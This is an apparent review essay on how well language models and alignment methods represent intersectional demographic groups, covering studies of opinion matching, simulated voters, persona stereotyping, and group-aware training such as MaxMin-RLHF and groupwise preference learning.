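Researchers who ask whose opinions language models reflect have mostly compared the models with groups that share a single attribute. They can report that a model's answers are far from those of Mormons or of people over 65, but not how far they are from those of older Mormon women. A few recent studies look at combinations of attributes and find large errors, but it is harder to establish that those errors are specific to the combinations.

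### What single-axis studies found

Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA in 2023 and used it to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. None of the models closely matched the views of people aged 65 and over, Mormons or widowed people.

Human feedback seemed to make the match worse. OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict text, scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. Text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. It was further from both groups, especially the very conservative. Models tuned on feedback also moved toward the views of educated and wealthy people. The lean varied by topic, though, and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers about religion. Most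 models came slightly closer to a group when Santurkar and colleagues told them to answer as its members, but this closed none of the gaps.

Human feedback reaches a language model through a reward model, so it matters which opinions reward models favor. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models. It gave each one a survey question with every possible answer in turn, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with people's answers.

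How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the seven models tended to match the same groups best. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models best matched Southerners with less formal education, and prompting did not remove this skew. Santurkar and colleagues had found almost the reverse in tuned language models.

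Part of this shared ranking may come from how divided each group is. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces nearly even percentages, which are closest to those of the most divided groups. People with extreme political views were among the worst matched, and they are probably less divided than moderates. Elle's definition of a group allows combinations of attributes, but the OpinionQA rankings still cover single-attribute groups.

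Many studies are less detailed than that. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers, available by December 2024, on whether language models represent demographic groups. It classified 29 percent as concluding that models do, 34 percent as finding partial success and 32 percent as finding that models do not. Of the favorable papers, 30 percent gave only an overall result, with no breakdown by group. Among papers that named no target population, 45 percent were favorable, compared with 22 percent of those that explicitly studied the United States and 11 percent of the nine that studied the whole world. This fits the suspicion that vague tests make models look more representative than they are, although the review also counted a paper as favorable if it successfully reduced a bias, which is different from showing that a model represents a group.

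Researchers who create intersectional personas may still not report results for them. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a paper on giving psychological questionnaires to models, combines two genders with five ethnicities but plots the answers separately by gender and by ethnicity. It reports almost no significant differences, but these averages could hide differences among the ten combinations.

### Simulated voters

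Election surveys allow a cleaner test, because each respondent reports a vote that researchers can compare with a model's prediction. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used surveys of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. The researchers gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, short profiles of 10,912 people who had voted for one of the two main candidates. Each profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. The models then predicted each person's vote.

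For 2020, Claude got 84.8 percent of the voters right and Llama got 85.8 percent. Many of the mistakes canceled out, so Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off and Llama's was 1.4 points off. But both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by about 14 points. Their estimates for Black voters were within 1 point, so an audit that checked only the largest minorities would have missed the problem.

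The Native American figure comes from just 89 people. Errors for racial groups changed from one election to the next, but errors by gender were steadier. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points in the three elections and overestimated it among women by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points. This made its gap between men and women about three times the real one. Asking five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of voters.

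Qi and colleagues then divided each racial group by gender. The table shows Claude's largest error in each election. A minus sign means the predicted Democratic share was too low.

| Election | Worst racial group | Error | Worst group by race and gender | Error | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | White | −5.1 | White men | −13.9 | 1,205 |
| 2016 | Asian or Pacific Islander | +7.1 | Hispanic men | −17.5 | 80 |
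| 2020 | Native American | +13.5 | Native American women | +14.3 | 42 |

Splitting groups can never lower the worst error, so the increase alone means little. Qi and colleagues shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and recalculated the worst error to see how much of the increase chance would produce. For Claude, the shuffled error was at least as large as the real one in 1 percent of shuffles for 2012, 2.5 percent for 2016 and 100 percent for 2020. Claude's 2020 errors for Native American men and women were almost equal, so randomly splitting the same 89 people gave one group a larger error than either gender actually had. For Llama, only the 2016 increase was clearly larger than chance would produce.

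Even the results for 2012 and 2016 are not evidence that race and gender interact. The test has the same flaw that Rahul and colleagues found in audits that shuffle identities, so a significant result shows only that gender matters within racial groups, not that its effect differs between them.

The published figures allow a rough check against the additive baseline. For 2012, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was 5.1 points too low for White voters, 8.5 too low for men and 2.6 too low overall. Adding the first two errors and subtracting the overall error gives an expected error of 11.0 points for White men. The actual error was 13.9 points, so the separate errors account for most of it.

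The same is true of the error that recurred most often, a predicted Democratic share 15 to 22 points too low for Hispanic men and for Hispanic voters with no more than a high school education. Llama's error for Hispanic men was 21.2 points in 2016, and addition predicts 12.7 + 13.7 − 4.7 = 21.7. In 2012 it was 15.4 points, and addition predicts 12.9, a difference that chance could easily produce with 266 people. Hispanic men are still represented much worse than Hispanic voters or men in general. But the cause seems to be two ordinary errors in the same direction, so correcting either one should help.

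### Which labels help

Qi and colleagues traced the errors to the labels in the profiles. When they gave Claude only a voter's gender, it predicted that men would vote for one candidate and women for the other in all 20 repetitions. The real gap between men and women in 2020 was about 5.5 points, so the predicted gap was 18 times too large. With the full profile, it was 3.6 times the real gap. For race, the full profile brought the predicted gaps close to the real ones.

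Leaving gender out of the profile cut Claude's largest gender error in 2020 from 10.7 to 6.2 points and Llama's from 4.9 to 3.8. Leaving out education cut Claude's largest education error from 10.9 to 3.9. Leaving out race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40 percent for both models, and Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. The rest of the profile evidently couldn't account for how Black Americans vote. None of these changes significantly reduced accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to which labels a profile should include.

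These tests measure how removing a label affects the groups defined by that label. They do not show how removing gender affects results for Hispanic men, although the additive pattern suggests it would help.

Instructing the models to be fair did not work. Qi and colleagues told them to consider individual factors such as ideology and to avoid underrepresenting the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, and its worst racial error in 2012 rose from 5.1 to 14.0. The instruction implies that members of a community share a preference, and Claude overestimated Democratic support even more for groups where its estimates were already too high. Llama's worst racial errors did not change significantly.

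### Stereotypes

A model that answers as a member of an intersectional group can stereotype the group, portray its members as too similar, or miss something specific to that combination of identities. The evidence is strongest for stereotyping, because it appears in predicted votes, in free text and in models of different generations.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models answer more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans for a study of 16 identities, four of which combined race and gender: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined members of another group would. The researchers then asked four models from 2023 to answer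 as each identity and compared the results with both sets of human answers.

Researchers expected language models' answers to resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than answers from the group's own members. Models learn from online text, which rarely states who wrote it, and passages that mention "a blind person" are often written by someone else. For a question about what it is like to have a given identity in America, the researchers made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures and four models. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

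Models' answers for Black men and Black women were often closer to those groups' own answers when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of a label such as "Black man". This was less true for White men and women. The experiment did not test whether the models' answers for Black women differed from a combination of their answers for Black people and for women.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) covered more combinations, crossing five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. They had five open models write descriptions of themselves as members of each of the 15 groups, and looked for words that were significantly more common for a group than for White or male personas. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most such words. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were not,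 compared with at most 0.8 percent for other groups.

The most frequent distinctive words for a combination of race and gender often included words associated with each label. Descriptions of Black nonbinary people shared "african" and "resilience" with descriptions of Black men, and "identity" and "binary" with descriptions of other nonbinary people. Lutz and colleagues don't treat all distinctive words as stereotypes, but they reasonably object to self-descriptions that differ so much by race and gender, since people rarely describe themselves mainly in those terms.

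The prompt's format made a large difference. The models used fewer distinctive words when the prompt supplied a surname and title, such as "Ms. Garcia", or gave the person's identity as interview answers. On survey questions, the interview format also brought the best model, OLMo 2 7B, closer to people's real opinions. That model matched Hispanic people's survey answers better than White people's, even though Hispanic personas were among the most stereotyped in free text. An auditor who measured only survey answers would have missed the stereotyping.

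Evidence from real people at intersections of age and ethnicity is more mixed. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) compared 12 personas, combining two ages, two genders and three ethnicities, with six groups of human raters. The two tasks were judging the sentiment of sentences and answering commonsense questions. The personas had little effect on the models' answers. Where they did harm, it was greatest for older African Americans, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to stereotyping. However, the tasks leave little room for differences in values, and the human groups were not divided by gender, so personas that differed only in gender were compared with the same group.

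### Lost variety

Members of a group disagree with one another, and a model can get their average answer right while varying its answers too little. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question. By almost every measure, nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

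The researchers connect this to intersectionality by arguing that a uniform picture of women erases the differences between Black and White women. That is plausible, but they can't tell from their measures whether a model left out those differences or the ordinary disagreements between individuals. Lutz and colleagues found the least variety for nonbinary personas, and less for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for others.

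By contrast, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found that models' answers were more spread out than real people's, for personas with one, two or three attributes. This is probably because they asked a model to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the options, so it could give every option a share. Wang and colleagues asked for one answer at a time, so a model could give its most likely answer again and again. In an extreme example, Lutz and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B assigned more than 99.9 percent probability to a single survey option in 88 percent of cases.

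Williams and colleagues note that earlier studies also found models' answers less diverse than people's, especially when the models had been instruction-tuned. This lack of diversity is therefore well documented when models answer as individuals, but it does not appear in everything they produce about a group.

### Whether models combine identities

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that assigning certain personas made a model worse at reasoning tasks, but that combining two such personas led to higher accuracy than using either alone. If the disadvantages simply added up, the combination should have lowered accuracy further. One possible explanation is that the model did not fully use both labels.

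Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this idea using 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021 and eight models. They compared the models' answers with those of every group of at least 20 respondents who shared up to three attributes. Their method relies on a model making characteristic mistakes about each label. Suppose a model simulating Black people puts the first of three answers 10 points too high and the second 10 points too low. When it simulates Republicans, it puts the second 10 points too high and the third 10 points too low. If it uses both labels for Black Republicans, the mistakes should add together, leaving the first answer 10 points too high, the second correct and the third 10 points too low. If it ignores race, its mistakes will look like those it makes about Republicans.

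For all eight models, a single label's mistakes matched better than both labels' mistakes added together in 75 to 82 percent of cases. The test somewhat favors single labels because it uses whichever of the two labels fits better. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial cases from the mistakes of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A single label matched better in 40 percent of the cases built by adding both sets of mistakes, and in 84 percent of those built from only one set. The model's real result was 78 percent, so it behaved much more like a model that drops a label. Adding the two sets also counts mistakes common to every prompt twice, but correcting for this didn't change the conclusion.

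Newer models did no better. The figure was 79 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, although GPT-5.5's answers were much more accurate than GPT-4o mini's. Telling models to use both identities, or to reason step by step first, did not help. With three labels, the sum of all three was the best match in only 8 to 10 percent of cases.

(The voter study does not contradict this, even though the errors for Hispanic men came close to a sum. Qi and colleagues always gave the models the whole profile and then averaged the predictions by group, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared prompts that contained different numbers of labels.)

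The models also kept the label that mattered more to real people's opinions only 53 to 58 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 to 52 percent. They dropped race and religion, which shift real opinions the most, too often and kept gender too often. GPT-4o mini mainly dropped minority labels, such as Black, Hispanic, Jewish and atheist, and kept "White" more often than it should have. Llama 3.1 8B already neglected race before any instruction tuning, so human feedback can't have been the main cause in that model.

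A model that drops race from "Black Republican" has failed to add the effect of race to the effect of party, which is simpler than capturing an interaction between them. In the same surveys, the typical two-attribute group differed from the public by almost exactly the sum of what its separate attributes predicted, and groups became more distinctive as attributes were added. This near-additivity agrees with the small average interactions in ratings of AI safety. Because these surveys contain few true interactions, there is little evidence about whether models miss them. Averages over hundreds of thousands of comparisons could still hide a strong interaction in a few groups or on a few questions.

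Other tests confirm that models have trouble predicting which groups differ. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on four questions from the World Values Survey, across up to 687 groups defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the same average answer was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests.

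da Silva and colleagues also measured whether the pairs of cells that differed most in the survey differed most in the model's answers. The median score was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Sampling error in small cells would keep even a perfect model below 1, but probably not that far below. Nor was the trouble only that models made groups too similar. Of the nine tests in which an unmodified model exaggerated the differences between cells, only one had a score above 0.1.

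Sometimes one label accounts for nearly all the accuracy a model gains from a description of a person. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 questions as people from 30 European Social Survey countries. When the models were given only a person's age and gender, their country averages had no useful correlation with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve the results, and the models' answers provided almost no information about individuals within a country.

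Teaching models to combine labels would not be enough to make them accurate, because they also misrepresent each separate group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o mini's answers for single labels, and the result was slightly less accurate than its answers for the pair, which put about 24 percent of respondents in the wrong place. When they added up real survey figures for the single groups instead, the error fell to about 6 percent, roughly what sampling error alone would produce. For a typical opinion question, a researcher who has survey results for Black people, Republicans and the whole public can therefore estimate the views of Black Republicans more accurately with simple arithmetic than by asking the model to play one.

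## Can one model be trained to serve many overlapping groups?

A developer who finds that a model misrepresents Muslim women can try to retrain it on people's preferences. But the usual method disadvantages small groups because it fits a single reward model to everyone's choices.

### How a majority outweighs a minority

Suppose 80 percent of raters pick response A over response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20 percent pick B nine times out of ten. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of all comparisons, and the best-fitting single reward model scores A higher by log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Separate reward models would score A higher by 2.20 for the majority and B higher by 2.20 for the minority. The single model's score difference is therefore off by about 1.2 for the majority and 3.2 for the minority.

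Further training makes the imbalance worse. The standard training objective is maximized by multiplying each response's original probability by e^(score/c) and rescaling, where c is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model starts by giving A and B equally often and c is 0.25, it ends up giving A 98.5 percent of the time, so the minority, who would pick B in nine comparisons out of ten, almost never get it.

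*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the figures were 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

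They also prove what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the gap between how well a shared model serves a group and how well a model trained for that group alone would serve it. Under some simplifying assumptions about rewards,

gap ≥ constant × distinctiveness × (1 − group's share of raters)

With two groups, distinctiveness is the distance between their preferences. The last factor is 0.8 for a group that makes up 20 percent of raters and 0.99 for one that makes up 1 percent. So once a group is a minority, this minimum depends more on how much the group disagrees with others than on its exact size.

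### Raising the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the average with a rule from egalitarian political theory, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The method has to find the groups first, and it works like this:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
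4. Have each group's reward model score the language model's responses, and find the group with the lowest average.
5. Train the language model to raise that group's score, then go back to step 4.

Step 4 compares scores between groups, but people's choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every response's score for the worst-off group wouldn't change its predicted choices, but the group would no longer look worst off. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) handles a similar problem by assuming that every score has the same known average under a baseline model. In its framework, groups share objectives such as helpfulness and safety but weight them differently.

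In a small experiment with movie reviews, 80 percent of simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This case is easy because one review can please both groups. When groups want incompatible answers, MaxMin-RLHF can't avoid the gap in the impossibility result, because it still trains one model for everyone. In the example with A and B, it would give each response half the time if both groups' scores averaged zero.

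The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2. On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model's responses to the original model's 57.5 percent of the time when judging for one group and 60.0 percent when judging for the other. With ordinary training on a ten-to-one mix of raters, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 percent. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on an equal mix, where the figures were 56.0 and 52.0 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

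After four rounds of step 2, the method had sorted every simulated rater correctly, but there were only two groups, and each rater belonged to exactly one. A Muslim woman's choices would count toward only one group, even if she agrees with other women on some questions and with Muslim men on others.

### Why separate training fails when groups overlap

A developer can train a separate model for each group if the groups don't overlap. But a Muslim woman over 60 belongs to at least three groups, and three separately trained models may give her three different answers.

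If the developer instead trained a separate model for every combination of group memberships, many of the models would have too few people to learn from, because K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present a method for training one system that takes a user's group memberships into account. The method needs only one comparison from each user, and they prove a guarantee that holds for every listed group at once.

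### What distortion measures

The guarantee concerns how much people value the responses they get, which is hard to learn from comparisons. Suppose that 60 percent of users value response A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60 percent of comparisons, but its average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for B.

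Distortion compares a system with the best fixed lottery for a group. A fixed lottery assigns the same probabilities to the possible responses for everyone in the group, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B.

distortion = average value from the group's best fixed lottery / average value from the system

A system that always gives A has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. A distortion of 1 means the system does as well as the best lottery. Distortion can fall below 1 because a system that knows its users can give different responses to different members.

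Some randomness in people's choices helps, because people who barely prefer A will often pick B. Brodkey and colleagues use the standard reward model's formula for choices, but replace the difference in scores with β times the difference in value to the person choosing. With a larger β, choices follow values more reliably. With β = 1, B, which has the higher average value, now wins 58 percent of the comparisons in the example.

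### The groupwise method

The method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, chooses among a fixed set of responses to one prompt. It works roughly as follows:

1. Give every listed group its own lottery and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, blend the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, according to their weights.
3. Draw one response from this blend and another at random from the rest, and ask the user which is better.
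4. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery toward the winner and away from the loser. Raise the group's weight if its lottery favored the winner over the loser more strongly than the blend did, and lower it if it favored the winner less.
5. Repeat with new users. The finished system averages the blends from all the rounds.

A Muslim woman's choice in step 4 updates both the lottery for women and the lottery for Muslims, so the method doesn't have to divide the data between the two groups.

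Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough users, no fixed lottery would beat the system by more than a small margin among the members of any listed group. The margin is the lottery's share of wins minus its share of losses. This limits the distortion for every listed group to

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit on distortion | Guaranteed share of the best lottery's value |
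|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

No method can guarantee less distortion in the worst case, where a person's groups are unrelated to what that person wants. The guarantee is much better for groups whose members agree. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the system is allowed to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

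The number of users required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and inversely with the smallest group's share of users. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 at most triples that number, while shrinking the smallest group from 10 percent of users to 1 percent multiplies it by about ten.

### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on human preferences using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated each rating as the coffee's value to that person and generated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who worked from home.

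Among people whose ratings were not used for training, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the groupwise method and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one lottery for everyone that no other lottery beats. The worst-served group therefore got roughly 93 percent of the best lottery's value with the groupwise method and 78 percent with Nash learning. When the groupwise method ran with "everyone" as the only group, its average distortion was 1.25, so most of the improvement came from knowing people's groups.

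Serving the coffees at random, with no training, had a worst-group distortion of 1.12. Nash learning did better than random serving for the population as a whole but worse for the worst-served group. Older people, women and people with less expertise tended to disagree with the population about which coffees were best, so shifting the lottery toward popular coffees made these groups less likely to get the ones they preferred. The groupwise method beat random serving by much less than it beat Nash learning, and one version did slightly worse than random when the simulated choices were very noisy.

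In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the groupwise method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers. Personas are a poor substitute for people, so the coffee result is better evidence about human preferences. But the researchers chose some of the groups in the coffee experiment for disagreeing with the majority, which favors a method that uses groups.

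The proof does not explain the coffee result. When choices always follow ratings, β and the limit on distortion are both infinite. The experiment was also too small for the guarantee on comparisons to be informative. With about 3,000 users and a smallest group of 14 percent, the paper's formula limits a rival lottery's margin to about 2.5 at 95 percent confidence, but no margin can exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 1.4 million users. The method may work well with far fewer, as it did here, but the evidence for that comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

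### Intersections that nobody listed

None of the six coffee groups was an intersection, such as women over 45, and the guarantee covers only listed groups. Suppose that a developer lists women, Muslims and everyone. Muslim women value response B at 1 and A at 0, and everyone else values A at 1 and B at 0. Half of all Muslims are women, and Muslim women are 2 percent of all women. A system that always gives A has these results:

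| Group | Average value from always giving A | Average value from the best fixed lottery | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Muslims | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Muslim women (not listed) | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

Every listed group, including everyone taken together, has a perfect score, yet Muslim women get nothing they want. Muslims score perfectly because Muslim men and women disagree so completely that no fixed lottery could do better for the group as a whole. This is fairness gerrymandering in a system that learns preferences. The system could treat Muslim women differently, since it can identify them as members of both groups, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

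Overlap can also hide poor results for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an abstract example that fits race and gender well. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women and white women. Everyone wants A, but only Black women get it. Half of Black people and half of women get what they want, but only a third of the population does, because Black women count toward both groups.

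A developer can fix both problems by adding "everyone" and "Muslim women" to the list. Adding every possible intersection would increase the logarithm only modestly, but the smallest intersections would then determine how many users the guarantee requires.

### Reward models without named groups

Another approach is to keep people's disagreement without naming any groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models, give each a weight, and require the set to disagree as often as people do. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, then reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should score A higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

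average of (weighted share of reward models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)² ≤ ε

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses from the original language model. A gap of 10 percentage points on every pair gives an ε of 0.01.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard in the worst case, but Halpern and colleagues prove that the number needed for approximate calibration grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They train the first model to match the raters' split on each pair, then train each later model to correct the remaining error, readjusting the models' weights each time.

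On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to outperform any single model that picks one response outright from each pair. The single model had the advantage of being given the majority's choice on every pair, but it could not represent a 70–30 split, so it was a weak baseline for pairs where people disagreed.

The main advantage is that developers don't need to know who the raters are or which groups matter. They also don't need to assume that people who share a race or religion share an opinion. A developer could train a separate language model on each reward model, then draw one at random according to the weights, show several models' answers together, or let users choose a model.

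The drawback is that nobody can tell from the training data whose views the reward models represent. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D. Two reward models could fit these splits perfectly if one favored A and C and the other favored B and D. They could fit equally well if one favored A and D and the other favored B and C. If everyone who prefers A also prefers C, neither model in the second pair matches any real rater's views. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same splits, so their method cannot recover the hidden groups.

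A model can also ignore a small group's views and stay within the permitted error. If 2 percent of raters disagree with everyone else on every pair, ignoring them raises the average squared error by only 0.02², or 0.0004. The measure therefore has much the same weakness as the weighted gap in subgroup fairness. An auditor could still check whether any of the reward models predicts Muslim women's choices, but would need comparisons from raters known to be Muslim women, and the method was meant to work without that kind of data.

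### Models trained on one group's ratings

Training on different groups' ratings changes how a model behaves. Ali and colleagues had participants in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's responses about gender, then fine-tuned seven open models on those ratings. For each comparison, they trained one version on one group's ratings and another on an equal number of ratings from a contrasting group. They then used GPT-4o mini to score the models' new responses.

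Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects did not carry over to other measures. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

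Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, and raters who give most responses high marks may give a model less to learn from. The scores also reflect GPT-4o mini's judgment. For both reasons, they don't establish that Black participants' ratings made the models worse. To find out whether the training served Black participants better, the researchers would have to ask them to rate the new responses.

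How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's rating for each response reduced it by 15.8. Training only on responses that all raters agreed on reduced it by 3.9. The amount of data may explain part of these differences, since raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses. But training on the average rating, which leaves one rating per response just as majority voting does, reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, so the amount of data can't explain everything. Majority voting seems to discard useful information about how strongly people object.

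All the group comparisons use one attribute at a time. If half of the Black participants were women, a model for Black women would have had only about 350 ratings to learn from.

### Estimating groups' views without training

A developer can also try to represent intersections without retraining anything. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, have language models estimate how a country's population would answer a survey question. Their method works in five steps:

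1. Always use age and gender, and let a language model choose which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question.
2. List every combination of these attributes, and have a language model remove the implausible ones.
3. Write a persona for each remaining group, then several different perspectives that its members might hold.
4. Ask a language model how likely each answer is from each perspective.
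5. Average the results within each group, then across groups.

The researchers tested four models on questions from international surveys covering 131 countries. The distance between the models' answers and people's real answers was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. Fine-tuning on real survey answers worked better for one model and worse for the other three.

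Wu and colleagues also compared the estimates for intersections with individual survey responses. The average distance was 0.267, compared with 0.381 when the method generated only one perspective per group. Variety within groups helps, but this comparison cannot show whether the method captures real differences between groups. A harder test would be to compare the method with simply giving every group its country's average answer, which da Silva and colleagues found was usually at least as accurate as a model's separate estimates.

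Giving every group equal weight in step 5 worked better overall than weighting groups by their estimated size. That would be surprising if the estimates for each group were accurate, but Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for the groups with more weight. The weights are also rough. If 10 percent of a country's adults are Muslim and 30 percent are over 60, the method assumes that 3 percent are Muslims over 60, even if the country's Muslims are mostly young.

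The filter in step 2 is a bigger concern for intersectionality. Wu and colleagues recognize that a language model may judge a rare combination implausible and remove it, although real people belong to it. Those people would then have no influence on the estimate, and an auditor who looked only at the remaining groups would not notice.

### The cost of tailoring

A system has to know or guess which groups people belong to in order to give different groups different answers. The groupwise method needs this information both in training and in use. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts already have custom instructions, settings and memories of past conversations. But many people have good reasons not to tell a company their religion or sexuality. In the coffee study, people who did not report an attribute stayed in the "everyone" group but not in the groups defined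 by that attribute. Chatbot users who did not disclose an attribute would likewise get answers that ignored it.

Guessing a user's group works badly for small intersections. Suppose Muslim women are 2 percent of users, and a system correctly classifies 95 percent of them and 95 percent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it would correctly label 190 Muslim women and mislabel 490 other people as Muslim women. Only 28 percent of the people who got answers tailored to Muslim women would be Muslim women.

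Even correct group labels don't show what a particular person wants, since members of a group often disagree. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of models to a separate one for each user, partly because of the risk of echo chambers.

MaxMin-RLHF avoids the privacy problem because everyone uses the same model, but that model can't give different people incompatible answers. With pairwise calibrated rewards, a user could choose between models by saying what kind of answer she wants, without revealing her religion or sex.

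## Does measuring subgroups capture what intersectionality means?

Subgroup audits and the training methods built on them assume that a developer who gets good results for every subgroup has dealt with the problem that intersectionality describes. Many scholars of intersectionality disagree because they think subgroup measurements leave out most of the idea. The US government has a different objection. It does not want intersectionality built into the language models it buys.

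### Power and institutions

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticizes the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the approval rate, is about the same for every combination of attributes. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism together shape their lives, and not because they have the attributes "Black" and "woman" as such.
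2. Intersectionality is a framework for analyzing and challenging those systems of oppression.
3. A parity metric uses only people's attributes and their results. It contains no information about what produced the results.
4. A developer can therefore equalize the metric and leave the systems as they were.
5. So equal statistics are not enough for intersectional fairness.

A company with a face classifier like those tested in *Gender Shades* can lower its error rate for darker-skinned women by adding photographs of them to the training data. Kong also asks why the photographs were missing, and suggests that crowdworkers may think of white men when asked for human faces, and that teams of mostly white male engineers may not notice the gap. Both explanations are plausible, but Kong does not test them.

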